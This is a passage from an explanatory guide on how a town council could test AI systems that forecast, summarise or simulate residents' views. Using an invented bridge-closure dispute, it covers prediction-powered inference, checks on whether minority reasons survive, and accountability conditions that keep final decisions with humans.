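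To test the model's adaptability, the council could add that the bridge is the families' only route and run the prediction again. If the model now predicts 95% support for an open bridge, it can use local facts, but the council would have to make sure somebody supplies them. A good score would show only that the model could predict how many people held each view. The model might still give the wrong reasons for those views.

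### Compare with what the town does now

The town usually relies on hearings, so the council should test those too. Suppose 60 people attend a hearing on the bridge and 15 favour closure. That suggests 25% support, which is 29 points too low, so a model that forecasts 59% looks much better in comparison. But if a tenant at the hearing explained the problem with permits and the model's output never included it, the hearing was better at finding objections. The council should record both the error in each method's estimate of support and the objections that each method produced.

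Testing should also compare the system with interviews that cost the same. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of *r* randomly chosen people. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training.

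On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a forecast as accurate as a random sample of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The council could get the same accuracy by phoning 23 randomly chosen residents, who might also raise concerns such as the harvest. The error on some questions can be much larger than the typical error. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and the question about the bridge might be one of that kind.

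A second model is a poor check on the first. On the older surveys, the sixteen models combined were only about as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

Giving the model real survey answers helped much more. For demographic and political groups in an American poll, the strongest model's estimates were as accurate as polling 27 members of the group, but this rose to 163 when its prompt included the result for the whole population. A council might therefore survey the whole town and have the model estimate each group's views. That would still be risky for the farm families, because the town's overall result doesn't show who needs the bridge.

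### Combine the predictions with a real sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses real answers to correct a model's predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to language models, with people's answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as extra information.

The council would need a file with some details about every adult, such as age and address. The model uses these to predict each person's answer. The council then surveys a random sample and calculates:

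estimate = average prediction outside the sample + average of (real answer − prediction) inside the sample

Suppose the model predicts 59% support for closure among the 11,600 adults outside a sample of 400. Inside the sample it predicts 61%, but only 56% support closure. The model is 5 points too high for the sample, so the estimate for the town is 59 − 5, or 54%. The survey alone would have given a higher figure, 56%, because the sample happened to include slightly too many likely supporters.

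A model that is consistently too high does no harm, because the correction removes the error. Erratic predictions can make the original method less precise than the survey alone, however. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how closely the predictions track the real answers:

estimate = survey average + λ × (average prediction outside the sample − average prediction inside it)

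In the example, this is 56 + λ × (59 − 61). A weight of 1 gives the earlier 54%, and a weight of 0 removes the model's contribution and gives 56%. With the best weight and a large enough sample, the method is at least as precise as the survey alone.

The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between predictions and real answers. For *n* answers and *N* further predictions, the variance formula that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive implies an effective sample size of:

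*n* / (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to *n*/(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.5, 400 answers would be worth about 400/0.75, or 533. The figure is 527 with 11,600 further predictions and 457 with only 400. An increase from 400 to 527 would reduce the margin of error from 4.9 points to about 4.3.

A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic for political questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to 500 questions, then compared the twins' responses with those people's responses across 164 outcomes. The average correlation was about 0.2, and the twins did worse on politics than in other areas. At 0.2, adding AI predictions to 400 people's answers gives about the same precision as 417 people's answers alone.

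*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) measured the gain on 83 questions from two large American surveys. For average opinions, the best language model increased the effective sample size by 2.8%, which would turn 400 answers into 411. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys increased it by 7.5%. Language models were most useful for questions with no past answers to learn from. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) reported gains of up to about 15% in earlier demonstrations.

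A model that makes the estimate for the whole town more precise may not do the same for a small group. Suppose the model predicts that every adult has the average level of support in their group. Group membership accounts for about 34% of the variation in opinion on the bridge, so 400 answers combined with the predictions would give a town estimate about as precise as 600 answers alone. But the model makes the same prediction for everyone in the farm families, so the estimate for them is no more precise than their 60 answers alone would give. The council could also get the gain for the town without AI, by weighting the survey by each group's share of the population. The method also doesn't correct for people who don't reply, as Wei and Zhu caution.

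### Why a precise estimate isn't a considered opinion

Prediction-powered inference estimates how residents would answer the survey now. It corrects the estimate using real answers from people who haven't discussed the bridge, so the correction brings it closer to what residents think before discussion. A larger sample would make the council more certain of the 54%, but it wouldn't show whether, for example, 700 centre residents would change sides after hearing the farm families.

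In principle, the council could use answers from people who had just deliberated. But the method assumes that the answers are independent, and 40 members of an assembly influence one another. If one speaker persuaded half the room, the 40 answers would mostly be evidence about that one discussion. The council would need many separate, randomly chosen groups, which would cost far more than a survey.

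A model's own account of public opinion can't be relied on to show what a community values. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), which uses data from America in One Room, a US deliberative poll, found systematic biases in such accounts that could mislead policy decisions.

### Test whether minority reasons survive

The council also needs to know whether the system preserves the range of reasons residents give. Before the council runs it, a few people who know different parts of the community should talk to residents and list the reasons they hear. Suppose they find 20, of which 12 are common and eight come from only a few people. A system that recovers all 12 common reasons and two of the others scores 70%, although it has missed three-quarters of the minority reasons. The council should therefore score common and minority reasons separately.

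It should also repeat the test. Even if the tenants' objection appeared in ten runs out of ten, the system might still omit it about a quarter of the time.

The people who hold each reason should then read the system's version alongside one that an official wrote, without knowing which is which. They can judge whether a councillor who read each version would understand what they stand to lose. Nobody else can judge this, since a landowner might accept the wording "questions about how permits would work". If there are only a handful of tenants, the council should read every response and not rely on an average.

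Finally, about 20 residents should try to find the statements the system made on their behalf, correct one detail and withdraw a statement. The council can time them and check whether their changes affect the final result. The *Habermolt* site lets users correct or withdraw their agent's statements, but users aren't present when the agent makes them and may never read them. A council therefore shouldn't take a lack of corrections as approval.

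If the system fails any of these tests for a small group, the council shouldn't claim that the system speaks for that group. It can publish the group's own minority report instead.

### Decide who answers for the result

Passing every test wouldn't give the system any authority. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) raises concerns about accurate models as well as inaccurate ones. One example is a simulation of immigrants' behaviour, which could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. In the invented town, a forecast of which tenants would resist a permit scheme could help the council improve the scheme or help a landlord pressure those tenants.

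Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions. The first is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral. Such a simulation should play a significant part in a decision only if its developers have checked it against the community's own account of its experience, gathered data with the community's participation, and disclosed which differences within the group it can't capture. Otherwise the developers should leave the group out and say so prominently in the official record.

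The second condition is participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, and then help validate it. Before its output informs a recommendation, they should receive a plain-language account of the results and their limits, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation.

The third is accountability. The record should show who commissioned the simulation, who validated it and who chose the scenarios. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and people affected need a way to challenge the simulation's use. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish and keep updating a report on how they built and tested the simulation, who should interpret it, and how its use has gone.

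These demands are sensible, but two of them need care in a small town. Leaving the farm families out of the simulation would raise apparent support for closure from 54% to 64%, so the council would have to survey them separately and report both results together. Luo and colleagues also count any difference between a model's output and a community's reports as a failure of the model. This rule would protect the tenants from a bad forecast, but a landowners' association could also misreport what farmers think. A random survey is better for checking how many people hold a view, and people's own accounts are better for checking why they hold it.

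The objections to letting a model stand in for a community lead to five conditions that the council could write into its contract and standing orders:

- A named councillor or official answers for each decision and explains it without citing the model's output as a sufficient reason.
- The council publishes the claim, the pass mark, the recorded predictions, the results for each group and the supplier's name.
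- Residents can appeal, before the decision takes effect, to someone who neither bought nor tested the system.
- Permission to use the system expires after a year, or as soon as the supplier changes the model, and renewal requires a new test.
- Councillors or residents take the final vote, after the council has replied to objections, and remain free to reject the forecast.

A town that can't afford all this could share the testing with neighbouring towns. If it can't find an independent tester, it should limit the system to tasks that residents can easily check, such as suggesting questions for a hearing.

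### Match the evidence to the role

| Role | Evidence it needs | Result that should stop its use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting opinion | Forecasts recorded before a survey, then compared with real answers for each group and with simple forecasts | An error above the limit for a group with much to lose, or no improvement on a simple forecast |
| Summarising views | An independent list of reasons, judgements from the people who hold them, and links to the original letters | It omits a threat to someone's home, livelihood or access to a service, or the people affected reject its wording |
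| Combining views | Repeated runs, results for each group, and a rule that residents can check | The outcome changes between runs, or depends on a setting that someone chose after seeing the results |
| Mediating | Ratings from each side, critics' verdicts on the revision, and a before-and-after measure such as the Deliberative Reason Index | Critics say the final text has lost their objection, or participants can't report disagreement |
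| Acting as a delegate | The person's consent, and their own check of what it said, including on unfamiliar topics | It speaks on matters it knows too little about, or the person can't correct or withdraw what it said |
| Simulating an assembly | A match with a real panel before and after discussion, and a control in which agents can't see one another's arguments | Agents reach the same result without the exchange, or predict worse than assuming that nobody changes their mind |
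| Deciding | No accuracy test is enough | Any plan to make its output binding without a human vote |
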